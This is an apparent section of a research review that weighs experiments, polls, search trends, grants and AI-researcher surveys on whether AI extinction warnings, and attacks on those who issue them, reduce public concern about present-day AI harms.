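The distraction hypothesis assumes that people who read about extinction will worry less about biased software. The case against attacking x-risk advocates assumes that people who read such attacks will care less about present-day harms, or will stop trusting those who describe them. Experiments can test both assumptions by randomly assigning what people read, so that later differences in their answers probably come from the reading. Two political scientists have tested the distraction hypothesis this way. The nearest evidence on the effect of attacks comes from experiments about other subjects, such as medicine, vaccines and the climate movement.

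### Do extinction headlines crowd out other worries?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one experiment.

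Participants in the control group read no headlines. The other three groups read five headlines with their opening lines, one group about catastrophic risks from AI, one about immediate harms and one about benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the headlines would differ between groups in topic but not in style.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three measures:

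- capability, or how likely they thought it was that AI would cause, or be capable of causing, the outcome;
- likelihood, or how probable the outcome was within ten years;
- impact, or how significant it would be if it happened.

Study 1 used only the capability question. Hoes and Gilardi then realized that people might be mixing likelihood and impact in their answers, so Study 2 asked about each separately. Study 3 used all three measures.

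The table shows the effect of reading the existential-risk headlines. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. The adjusted figures account for the many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested.

| What people rated | Study and scale | Change in points | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
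| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | Study 2, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | Study 2, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

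If extinction headlines distracted people from immediate risks, the changes for those risks should be negative, but only one of the seven is. That change, a drop of 0.42 points in Study 2, is among the larger effects in the table and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Study 3 did not reproduce it, and was the better test because it had more participants and each of them rated every statement instead of one per category. Study 3's published p-value implies a margin of error from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a fall as large as the one in Study 2 is unlikely. However, half of Study 2's participants were British and none of Study 3's were, so an effect confined to British readers could have gone unnoticed.

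The participants already took immediate harms seriously. In Study 3, whichever headlines they had read, they rated immediate risks clearly higher than existential risks for capability and likelihood, and about equal for impact. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi says that people are "much more worried about present risks", but strictly speaking they found those risks more probable, not more serious. Somewhat oddly, catastrophe did not score higher for impact, perhaps because people had already put job losses and misinformation near the top of the scale, which left little room for anything worse.

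The rise of 0.18 points in Study 1 fits the idea that worries about different AI dangers reinforce each other, although the evidence for it was weaker in Study 3. An experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang also fits this idea. They gave people forecasts that "transformative AI" would arrive at dates ranging from 2026 to 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the earlier dates made people slightly more worried about their jobs but did not significantly change their views on government safety nets.

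These findings are good evidence against one version of the distraction hypothesis, in which reading about extinction promptly makes a person care less about bias. They are much less informative about the finite-attention model of Richards and colleagues, which is mostly about institutions. Hoes and Gilardi's participants read five headlines in one sitting, and months of coverage might reduce interest in other harms even if a few minutes of reading does not. The experimenters also asked everyone about immediate risks, whereas newspaper readers never see a story about hiring software if an editor drops it to make room for one about extinction. And participants could rate every danger as serious, while a legislator with time for one hearing has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, likewise treats the experiments as evidence against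 distraction in individuals and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes, too, says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

Another experiment did make people choose between messages. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children, with existential risk last. Trippenbach and his coauthors are campaigners who take extinction seriously and want the public to demand rules against it, so they had no obvious reason to want this result. The experiment measured which messages appeal to people, not whether one message draws attention away from another. Still,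 if the public finds talk of extinction this unappealing, it seems unlikely to distract many ordinary people from worrying about their jobs. Editors and legislators may respond differently.

None of the participants in these experiments read an attack on an x-risk advocate, and the effect of an attack is not necessarily the opposite of the effect of a warning. For example, someone who reads Seymour's essay in Jacobin learns both what Hubinger and Coxon predicted and why Seymour distrusts such predictions.

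### What attacks do to a claim

In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) compared attacks on scientists with attacks on their evidence. They gave scientific claims to 439 college students, and later to 199 American adults. The claims were invented or obscure, so that participants would not already have firm opinions about them. In one example, a Dr. Martinez reported that a chemical in a foot powder reduces the risk of some cancers. Some claims appeared alone, and others came with a sentence of criticism. Participants then marked on a six-point scale how far they favored or opposed the claim, not the scientist.

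The table shows how far each criticism moved people against a claim, in points on that scale.

| Criticism | Example | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed evidence | The study had no control group | −0.63 | −0.57 |
| Fraud in this research | Martinez fabricated data on the powder | −0.70 | −0.67 |
| Fraud in earlier research | Martinez fabricated data in an older paper | −0.79 | −0.93 |
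| Conflict of interest | The powder's maker pays Martinez as a consultant | −0.59 | −0.83 |
| Poor education | Martinez's university had very low standards | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Sloppiness | Other researchers think Martinez is sloppy | −0.15 | −0.12 |

Barnes and colleagues found that accusing a scientist of a conflict of interest or past fraud did about as much damage as pointing out a flaw in the study, although they had expected criticism of the evidence to do more damage than purely personal attacks. Attacks on competence had no reliable effect. Adding an accusation of fraud to an attack on the data did no further damage, perhaps because one serious criticism had already removed most of the trust that could be lost.

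Calling extinction warnings a "sales pitch" alleges a conflict of interest. If these results carry over to AI, that accusation could weaken belief in a warning about as much as a sound objection to the argument would. Marcus's remark that Coxon has no special authority on how the wider world works is closer to an attack on competence, and might have very little effect on belief.

But these results may not fully apply to Hubinger's case. Dr. Martinez's conflict of interest was easy to understand because he praised the product of a company that paid him. Hubinger's employer sells AI, but he says that AI may kill everyone, so a critic has to convince readers that frightening people is good for business before they see a conflict. Many readers also already have opinions about dangerous AI, if only from films. And AI scientists start with less public trust than Dr. Martinez did. In June 2025 the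 Annenberg Public Policy Center described survey research in which the public viewed them more negatively than scientists in general or climate scientists. That might make them easier to discredit, or attacks might do less damage because there is less trust to lose.

*Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation* (Ecker, Prike and colleagues, 2024) is the closest thing to a newer replication. In its first experiment, 292 Americans read invented news articles, most of which contained a false claim, such as that a blood-pressure drug also treats menopause symptoms. Ecker and colleagues then measured how much people relied on the claim in their reasoning, on a scale from 0 to 10. The average was 6.87 when nobody in the article challenged the claim. It was 5.17 when the article accused the source of a conflict of interest, 4.62 when an expert corrected the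 claim, and 4.17 when the article did both. For articles that never contained the claim, the average was 4.11.

Attacking the source's motives worked, as Barnes and colleagues had found, but correcting the claim worked better. The measured effect of personal attacks may also be too high, because every challenge told readers to disregard the original information. Personal attacks may matter more against extinction warnings than these results suggest, because nobody can correct a forecast about superintelligence with the authority of a gynecologist saying that a drug does not work. A personal attack might add only a little to a good rebuttal, but it may add more when the rebuttal is itself open to dispute.

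### What attacks do to the critic

Readers consider a critic's expertise when deciding how much to trust the person criticized. van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, showed people short news articles in which one scientist reported a finding and another called it debatable. They ran the experiment with 105 students, then 110 people from various countries, then 105 Australians. In all three groups, a dissenter from the relevant field lowered trust in the original scientist more than a dissenter from another field did. Among the students, trust averaged 5.83 out of 10 when the dissenter was from the relevant field and 6.54 when the dissenter was from another field.

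The dissenter's own financial or professional interests made surprisingly little difference to how readers judged the original scientist or the finding. Students took some account of them, but the other two groups did not. The Australians trusted a dissenter less if he or she had something to gain, but they didn't trust the original scientist more as a result. If people react to AI in the same way, an expert such as LeCun, who runs an AI company, could weaken trust in extinction warnings even among readers who are suspicious of his motives. Every article contained a dissenter, so the experiments can't show how much damage disagreement itself does.

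Rudeness seems to have little effect on how persuasive a message is. Schmid and Werner (2023), in *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism*, ran four experiments in which 3,226 Americans read invented social media arguments, some polite and some hostile, about vaccines or genetically modified food. In most comparisons, hostility changed a message's persuasiveness by less than a fifth of a standard deviation, the smallest effect they had decided to treat as meaningful. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.) Hostile rebuttals of misinformation still worked, and leaving the misinformation unanswered was harmful. But readers consistently rated hostile messages as less competent.

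Misrepresenting an opponent also made speakers seem less trustworthy and less reasonable in an experiment reported in *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success* (Younis, 2026). People read arguments between two speakers about which of two charities deserved a donation. The second speaker restated the first speaker's case accurately, distorted it, or did not restate it, and then gave the same argument in every version.

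These results suggest how attacks could harm discussion of present-day harms without making anyone distrust x-risk advocates. Suppose a writer caricatures Yudkowsky in one column and exposes a biased hiring system in the next. Readers who noticed the caricature may be less inclined to believe the exposé, and the attack would then have damaged the writer's own cause. Younis did not test whether people doubt a speaker's later claims, so this remains a guess. Critics could still act on it, since describing an opponent's view correctly has no downside for them.

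### Whether distrust spreads

Distrust can spread from one claim to others by the same person. In a second experiment with 564 people, Ecker and colleagues asked how much participants would believe new claims on related subjects from a source they had already read about in an article. Belief averaged 5.86 out of 10 when nobody had challenged the source, 4.60 when the article had accused the source of a conflict of interest, and 4.10 when it had accused the source of a history of false claims. These figures are for individual people, and accusing a media outlet of a poor track record did less damage.

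This makes it more plausible that attacks on Bender as a skeptic would also lead readers to trust her less on surveillance. An attack on Yudkowsky would have the same effect only if distrust spread from him to people who disagree with him about almost everything.

Distrust of one source can spread to others that seem related to it. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* describes an experiment on how people reacted to learning that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden in the 2020 American election. Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement trusted *Nature* less. They also trusted American scientists in general less, but this effect was considerably smaller. Biden supporters' trust in scientists didn't change significantly. *Nature* lost trust through its own action, not through someone else's attack, and American scientists have far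 more in common with *Nature* than Bender has with Yudkowsky, so any spread of distrust from x-risk advocates to their critics would probably be even weaker.

An unpopular group may also make related groups look better. Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank, and they have long disagreed about whether it helps or hurts the moderates. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments on this question with 2,772 Americans. Participants read about one activist group, whose goals and tactics varied, and then about a moderate group, whose description was always the same. In the climate experiment, the first group wanted either to phase out some uses of fossil fuels over 15 years or to end all use within a year. Its members either held peaceful marches and teach-ins or damaged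 companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars.

Radical tactics reduced support for the radical group but increased it for the moderate group. In the climate experiment, average support for the moderate group was 73.2 out of 100 when people had first read about violent activists and 69.3 when they had read about peaceful ones. In a similar experiment on animal rights, the figures were 5.25 and 5.01 on a seven-point scale. The effects were small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. The moderates apparently benefited because they looked less extreme by comparison, which made it easier for people to identify with them. Radical goals had no significant effect on support for the moderates in either experiment. Radical tactics also did not change people's views on the wider issues, such as climate policy.

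X-risk advocates and harm-focused groups do not fit this model well. A ban on superintelligent AI is a radical goal, but prominent x-risk advocates have mostly pursued their goals by writing books, signing open letters and talking to politicians. If the effect depends on tactics, they should do little to make harm-focused groups look moderate. It is also unclear which group the public would see as the moderate one. To someone who uses a chatbot at work every day, the claim that AI is a con may sound more extreme than a demand for safety tests. The public may not even see the two groups as parts of the same movement. Simpson and colleagues think the effect could extend to neighboring movements, but they did not test this.

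Simpson and colleagues suggest that moderates might gain more from a radical faction if they openly distanced themselves from it, and that opponents could cancel or reverse the benefit by persuading the public that the two are one group. If so, the effect of criticizing x-risk advocates would depend on whether the criticism separates the two camps or lumps them together. A harm-focused writer who says, "I am not predicting the end of the world, I am describing an insurer that uses software to deny claims," might gain support. The story that AI safety is a "psyop", which Johnston traced through industry insiders and political groups, could reduce that support if the public thinks it applies to everyone who wants AI regulated. Simpson and colleagues didn't test either possibility, and in their experiments neither group criticized the other.

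### Who delivers the warning

A few recent studies have varied who warns people about AI. In July and August 2026, the message-testing firm Engagious played scripts to groups of conservatives and liberals and recorded their reactions as they listened. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two versions. The first told people to worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. The second left out the executives and described the Hugging Face hack, which most participants had not heard about. It was much more persuasive, and it horrified many of them.

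Participants in the first round supported all six regulations that Engagious proposed, including required incident reports and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. If that holds for the wider public, an attack on advocates could weaken someone's belief in extinction risk without reducing their support for regulation. Focus groups are too small to establish this, and there was no control group. The improvement between rounds may also have come from other changes to the script.

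In a larger experiment in April 2026, 635 Chinese adults read a social media post about an AI risk. The post came from scientists, governments, AI companies, traditional media, popular science commentators or an AI system. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes the design, which measured trust in AI and in science before and after the post. The experiment could show whose warnings people believe, but it did not include personal attacks on the source of the warning.

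### An experiment that would test the claim

None of these experiments tests whether attacks on x-risk advocates undermine discussion of present-day harms, and nobody seems to have run one that does. It would not be hard to do. Researchers could assign people at random to read one of four things:

- an article that has nothing to do with AI;
- a warning in which an employee of an AI company explains why AI might cause human extinction;
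- the same warning, followed by a rebuttal of its argument, such as Marcus's objection that nobody has explained how a machine would kill everyone;
- the same warning, followed by an attack on its author, such as the charge that the warning is a sales pitch.

The rebuttal and the attack should be equally long and come from the same critic. Neither should mention present-day harms. If one did, the researchers could not tell whether people were reacting to the attack or to the reminder of those harms.

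Everyone would then answer the same questions. They would rate how much they worry about biased hiring software, fraud, surveillance and unsafe chatbots, and say whether they support particular rules for each. They would also have to choose between priorities, for example by dividing 100 points of government effort among several AI problems. To test whether distrust spreads between the camps, the researchers should also introduce a scientist who studies biased software and has never mentioned extinction, and ask how far participants trust that scientist.

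The researchers would repeat Hoes and Gilardi's test of distraction by comparing people who read only the warning with people who read the unrelated article. They would measure the effect of the attack by comparing people who read the warning and the attack with people who read only the warning. Suppose that concern about present-day harms averages 7.0 out of 10 after the warning alone. If it is 6.6 after the attack but still 7.0 after the rebuttal, personal attacks reduce that concern and criticism of the argument does not. If it is 6.6 after both, the personal element did not cause the drop, and people may worry less about AI in general once they doubt one of its dangers. If it rises to 7.3 after the attack, the attack has helped the critics' cause.

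The experiment would need a large sample, because attacks are likely to affect people's views of present-day harms less than their belief in the warning itself. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation, researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group, or 6,400 in all, which is fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited. They should also decide beforehand what size of effect would be too small to matter, as Schmid and Werner did. Otherwise "no significant difference" could mean either that attacks are harmless or that the experiment was too small to detect an effect.

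Some additions would make the results more useful. In one extra group, the attack could end with an example of a present-day harm, as many real attacks do. In another, the warning could come from a university professor with no shares in an AI company, who should be harder to accuse of having a financial motive. The researchers could also replace the warning with a skeptic's claim that AI is overhyped, followed by a rebuttal or a personal attack, to test whether attacks on skeptics do more damage. Sending participants a new article every week for two months would better match how the public encounters these disputes.

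Editors could also take part. Each would read one of the four versions and then choose three stories to print from ten proposals, several of them about present-day harms from AI.

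## Polls, search data and funding

Experiments that last a few minutes can't show how months of headlines affect the public, editors or donors. To find out whether attention to extinction has grown at the expense of present-day harms, researchers can look at what people worried about, searched for and funded over several years. Climate researchers have studied a similar question for longer and with better data.

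### The finite pool of worry

In the 1990s the psychologist Elke Weber proposed that people have a "finite pool of worry", so concern about the environment falls when other worries grow. *Credible Threat*, a study of attitudes to the coronavirus and climate change, also calls this a "worry budget". The 2008 recession seemed to support the idea, because doubts about climate change grew as people worried about the economy. The distraction hypothesis is a similar claim about AI, that a new worry about extinction reduces concern about present-day harms.

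The pandemic was a much harder test. In *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed 2,777 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019, then asked 1,858 of them the same questions in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. On three of four measures, people thought climate change was about as serious as before. On the fourth, its seriousness for their own families, the average rating fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. People had also become very slightly more convinced that climate change was real. When asked which was the bigger threat to the world, 55 percent chose climate change and 33 percent chose COVID-19.

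Evensen and colleagues also examined about 124 million tweets sent from the UK. The share that mentioned "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145 percent in the year before the pandemic to 0.064 percent in its first six months, even though people were about as worried about climate change as before.

Attention to a harm can therefore change without a matching change in worry about it, so the two versions of the distraction hypothesis need different evidence. The tweets offer some support for the fear that extinction will push biased software out of the news, but the survey does not support the fear that the public will stop caring about it.

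A third of the survey's original participants did not return for the second round, and climate protests and Australian wildfires between the two rounds might have raised climate concern enough to hide a drop. Evensen and colleagues doubt this, because people who had heard about those events did not change their views more than others did. Other studies found that climate worry fell during the pandemic or during armed conflicts, and *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health, calls the evidence for a finite pool of worry mixed.

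Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change may have become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. If familiar worries are harder to displace, headlines about extinction should do little to reduce people's fear of scams or unemployment, which are much older than AI. Worry about biased algorithms is newer and more technical, so it may be easier to displace.

### Searches, followers and grants in 2023

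In late 2023, an analyst working in AI governance made the first attempt to check the distraction hypothesis against such data for AI. The analyst was closer to the safety camp than to the ethics camp. After comparing the months before and after that spring's open letters, the analyst concluded that attention to existential risk had probably not reduced attention to present-day harms, although no single piece of evidence was strong.

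The most ambitious part used Google searches from January 2022 onwards to estimate whether interest in existential risk affects searches for, say, Emily Bender. The analyst assumed that general interest in AI drives searches about both, and used a statistical model to remove its influence. Any relationship that remains should be the effect of interest in existential risk, provided nothing else drives both kinds of search.

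The table shows some of the results in standard deviations, a measure of how much searches for a topic usually vary. The last column compares the months after existential risk became big news with the months between ChatGPT's release and that point.

| Search topic | Estimated effect of x-risk interest | 95% interval | Actual change in searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |
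| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to +0.39 | +0.5 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | +0.06 to +0.49 | +0.3 |
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | +0.20 to +0.59 | −0.1 |

The analyst tested 14 topics, people and organizations. For ten of them the interval included zero, so the data were compatible with no effect. Among the other four, interest in existential risk apparently reduced searches for copyright and AI ethics, and increased searches for Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI.

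Three rows look contradictory. Searches for copyright and AI ethics rose sharply despite negative estimated effects, and searches for Bender fell slightly despite a positive one. This can happen if other causes were stronger. Copyright is also a very broad search term, and much of the interest in it is unrelated to AI.

A hidden cause could easily distort the model's estimate for Bender. Suppose a chatbot produces messages about wanting to be free, and newspapers cover the story for weeks. Some readers search for "AI extinction", and others look up Bender, who explains why chatbots seem to have desires. Both searches would rise together, even though nobody looked up Bender because of interest in extinction.

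If, after allowing for general interest in AI, each extra standard deviation of this chatbot coverage raises x-risk searches by 0.8 standard deviations and searches for Bender by 0.5, the model could show an effect where none exists. In a week when x-risk searches are one standard deviation above normal, the coverage will on average be 0.8 standard deviations above normal, so searches for Bender will be higher by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The model's estimate would be 0.4, the same as the published one, even though the true effect was zero. A hidden cause that raised one kind of search and lowered the other could produce a negative estimate like the one for copyright.

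There is some reason to suspect this happened. As a check, the analyst estimated the effect of interest in existential risk on searches for well-known x-risk advocates, who ought to benefit from it. The estimate was 0.3 for Stuart Russell but only 0.1 for Yudkowsky, who had just argued in *Time* magazine that AI development should be shut down. Interest in extinction is unlikely to have increased searches for Bender more than searches for Yudkowsky, even relative to how much each usually varies, so the estimates probably reflect something else.

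On Twitter, people who focus on present-day harms gained followers at least as fast during and after the spring of 2023 as before. Bender, Arvind Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, each had a sudden jump around then or soon afterwards. The boom in AI may explain much of this. But the quarrel may also have brought these critics followers, because journalists wanted responses to the extinction warnings from people who disagreed with them. Those new followers may have come for the quarrel and paid little attention to posts about biased software.

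Funding is a better measure of commitment. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, another group concerned with present-day harms, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. The MacArthur Foundation raised its support for AI for the People from $100,000 a year to $175,000, but the analyst's list shows no renewal of its two-year, $1 million grant to the Distributed AI Research Institute from 2021. In November 2023, ten foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present-day harms but did not say over how many years.

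These grants make a sudden collapse in funding very unlikely. They are weaker evidence against slow displacement, since foundations can take months to approve a grant and longer to change their priorities. The two camps also tend to have different donors, and effective altruists might never have paid for campaigns against biased software. To draw money away from the Algorithmic Justice League, existential-risk advocates would have to win over a foundation like Ford, or attract new donors who would otherwise have funded work on present-day harms. A list of grants to one camp can't show whether they attracted such donors.

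The 2023 data also predate the largest bursts of attention to extinction. In September 2026, a single post in Jacob Coxon's resignation thread had 24.1 million views within two days, as Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) shows. If extinction crowds out other subjects, the effect should be easier to find in those weeks than in 2023. The most direct test would be to count stories about scams, surveillance and biased software in the same newspapers before and after the thread. Search and follower data are poor substitutes because they reflect readers' interests rather than what editors left out.

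### What the public fears most

In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, 53 percent thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63 percent thought the same about AI escaping human control, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Yet 85 percent of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. People can evidently tell a pollster that extinction is likely without treating it as urgent.

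Present-day harms rank high when people compare a range of concerns. Travis M. summarizes a study by Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decision-making, that covered 16 common worries about AI. Participants were most worried about misinformation, scams and authoritarian control. They rated the rest, including job losses, plagiarism, low-quality AI content and people's relationships with AI, well below those three. Fifty-five percent were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, while only 2.4 percent were more worried for themselves than for society.

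British opinion is similar. In a 2023 survey by the UK's Office for National Statistics, the public's top three concerns were disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime, followed by worse customer service.

Neither extinction nor algorithmic bias, one of the subjects AI ethics researchers have studied most, is at the top of these lists. The public seems to worry most about being deceived, robbed or watched. Authoritarian control fits either camp's concerns, because governments already use AI for surveillance and a much more capable system could make a dictatorship permanent.

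At the time of Clearer Thinking's study, overall concern about AI did not yet differ significantly by political alignment, although conservatives were slightly less worried about inequality and discrimination. Bristow and colleagues had feared that a feud between the camps would draw AI into partisan politics.

Politicians' views matter more directly for legislation. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 local elected officials in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. The extinction statement came out midway through the second round. Across the two rounds, most officials expected AI to bring more surveillance, misinformation and political polarization. Support for regulating AI rose, most among Republicans, a majority of whom favored it by 2023.

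State legislators also worked on present-day harms. They introduced 191 bills on AI in 2023, more than five times as many as in 2022, according to Hatz and colleagues. The 14 that became law included rules on police use of AI, on profiling and on deepfakes in political advertisements.

Political interest in ordinary AI harms grew in the same year that extinction first became a major news story, which is evidence against a strong form of crowding out. But ChatGPT appeared between the two survey rounds and may have caused the whole increase. Each round also sampled officials separately, so the results can't show how any one official's priorities changed.

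### Two surveys of AI researchers

Each camp favors a different survey of AI researchers. X-risk advocates cite the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace runs at AI Impacts, a research project with ties to the AI safety community. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 round, which surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Alexander used this survey to show that more than half of researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or something similarly bad.

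Skeptics can cite *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), which reports a survey of 4,260 researchers from June and July 2024. The team sorted 3,718 written answers to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" into categories, and only about 3 percent concerned existential risk.

The results from AI Impacts and from O'Donovan and colleagues are compatible because the two surveys asked different questions. A researcher might put the chance of extinction at 10 percent, see misinformation every day and name misinformation as the main worry. This person would be counted as taking extinction seriously in the first survey but not in the second.

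A question that allows one answer also makes almost every worry look small:

| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Energy and resource use | 1.4% |
| Fraud | 0.9% |

If the 3.4 percent figure means that researchers don't care about extinction, then the 4.5 percent figure means that they don't care about bias, which few present-harms critics would accept. The results also depend on how answers were categorized. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, notes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that a larger group worried about controlling or aligning future AI. Together, the categories for existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, unspecified safety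 fears and human disempowerment account for at most 12 percent. The true share may be lower because one answer could belong to as many as three categories. Worries about how people use AI were still much more common, at nearly 25 percent.

The surveys' organizers have criticized each other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for the probability of extinction treats researchers as forecasters and hides how uncertain they are. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also argues that such questions promote the idea of extinction. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that different wordings gave similar answers, and that even rough guesses disprove the old assumption that nobody working in AI is worried.

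Grace also says that only 4 percent of the people O'Donovan and colleagues contacted took part, compared with 15 percent for AI Impacts' 2023 survey. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6 percent, but this counts everyone who started the survey. They analyzed 4,260 responses from 99,516 invitations, or 4.3 percent, so Grace is right. AI Impacts also did more to avoid a lopsided sample, by paying participants and not mentioning risk in its invitations.

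Another suspicion is that people who already fear extinction are more willing to answer AI Impacts' questions. Grace tested this with the 2023 data and found that researchers who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 5 percent, the same as everyone else. This is good evidence against the suspicion, but it is a weaker response to the complaint about wording, since people who have never thought about a question are probably the most easily influenced by its wording.

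The typical AI researcher is much less worried than the typical existential-risk advocate. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers from the existential-risk and AI safety communities put the probability of extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 at a median of 25 percent.

### Worrying about both

If worries about AI compete, people who fear extinction should care less about other harms. The minimum overlap between the two concerns can be calculated from the 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers. *Researchers Weigh in on AI Concerns*, published by the conservative polling project America's New Majority Project, reports that 86 percent were substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information. Between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

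On the lower figure, 38 percent of researchers took extinction seriously. Only 14 percent were not seriously concerned about false information, so even if all of them belonged to the 38 percent, 24 percent of researchers would still hold both worries. At least 63 percent of those who took extinction seriously were therefore also seriously concerned about false information, and the true share is probably higher. Manipulation of public opinion seriously concerned 79 percent of researchers, and authoritarian control 73 percent, so many of the same people must have had those worries too.

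O'Donovan and colleagues found a related pattern. About half of their participants thought that artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most mental tasks, was inevitable. This group was more likely than those who disagreed to name existential risk or alignment as its main worry (5 percent against 1 percent), but it was also more likely to name privacy, which AI already harms (5 percent against 2 percent). Those who disagreed were more likely to name hype (10 percent against 2 percent).

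Some of the most common worries don't belong to either camp. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three kinds of risk, out of 24, that most concerned them for the years up to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 percent of the experts, followed by centralized power at 23.5 percent and disinformation at 22.1 percent. Dangerous AI capabilities were chosen by 21.6 percent.

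*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The concerns they raised most often were that power would become concentrated and that AI would speed up progress out of public view. Critics of technology companies have similar worries for different reasons.

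More recent opinion appears to favor caution. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of AI researchers wanted to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems. A researcher could want this because of extinction, unemployment or cyberattacks, so the result does not show support for either camp.

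### Why trends reveal little about the critics

Polls, search data and grants are relevant to the distraction hypothesis, but they are much less useful for judging the effect of attacks on x-risk advocates, because none of the figures above measures how many attacks people saw. The attacks also tend to appear around the same time as the warnings. The extinction statement was published on May 30, 2023, and *Nature* published its editorial against talk of AI destroying humanity in June. A comparison of April with July would therefore measure the combined effect of the warnings, the criticism and everything else that happened in AI between those months.

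A poll could show no change because opposite effects cancelled out. Suppose that extinction warnings make people warier of AI in general and so raise concern about biased software by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale, while attacks on the people who issued the warnings lower it by 0.2. Both sides would probably misread the poll as evidence that they had done no harm. The x-risk advocates would be right about their warnings, but the critics would be wrong, because their attacks had lowered concern.

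Polls about dangers also can't show whether the public knows that there are two camps. An attack on Yudkowsky is more likely to hurt Bender if people think they are allies. Pollsters could test what people know by describing a few prominent people and asking what each warns about and which of them agree. People's fears overlap, which is a reason to expect confusion. Someone who worries about both extinction and scams has no particular need to sort the people who talk about them into sides.

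A panel like the one Evensen and colleagues used would help if it also recorded what people read. Researchers could question the same people before and after a major warning, then compare those whose usual publication attacked the people behind the warning with those whose publication only reported it. This would not be an experiment, because people choose what they read. Regular readers of Jacobin may well follow different stories about surveillance than readers of the financial press do, regardless of what either prints about Coxon.

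## Studies of the research literature

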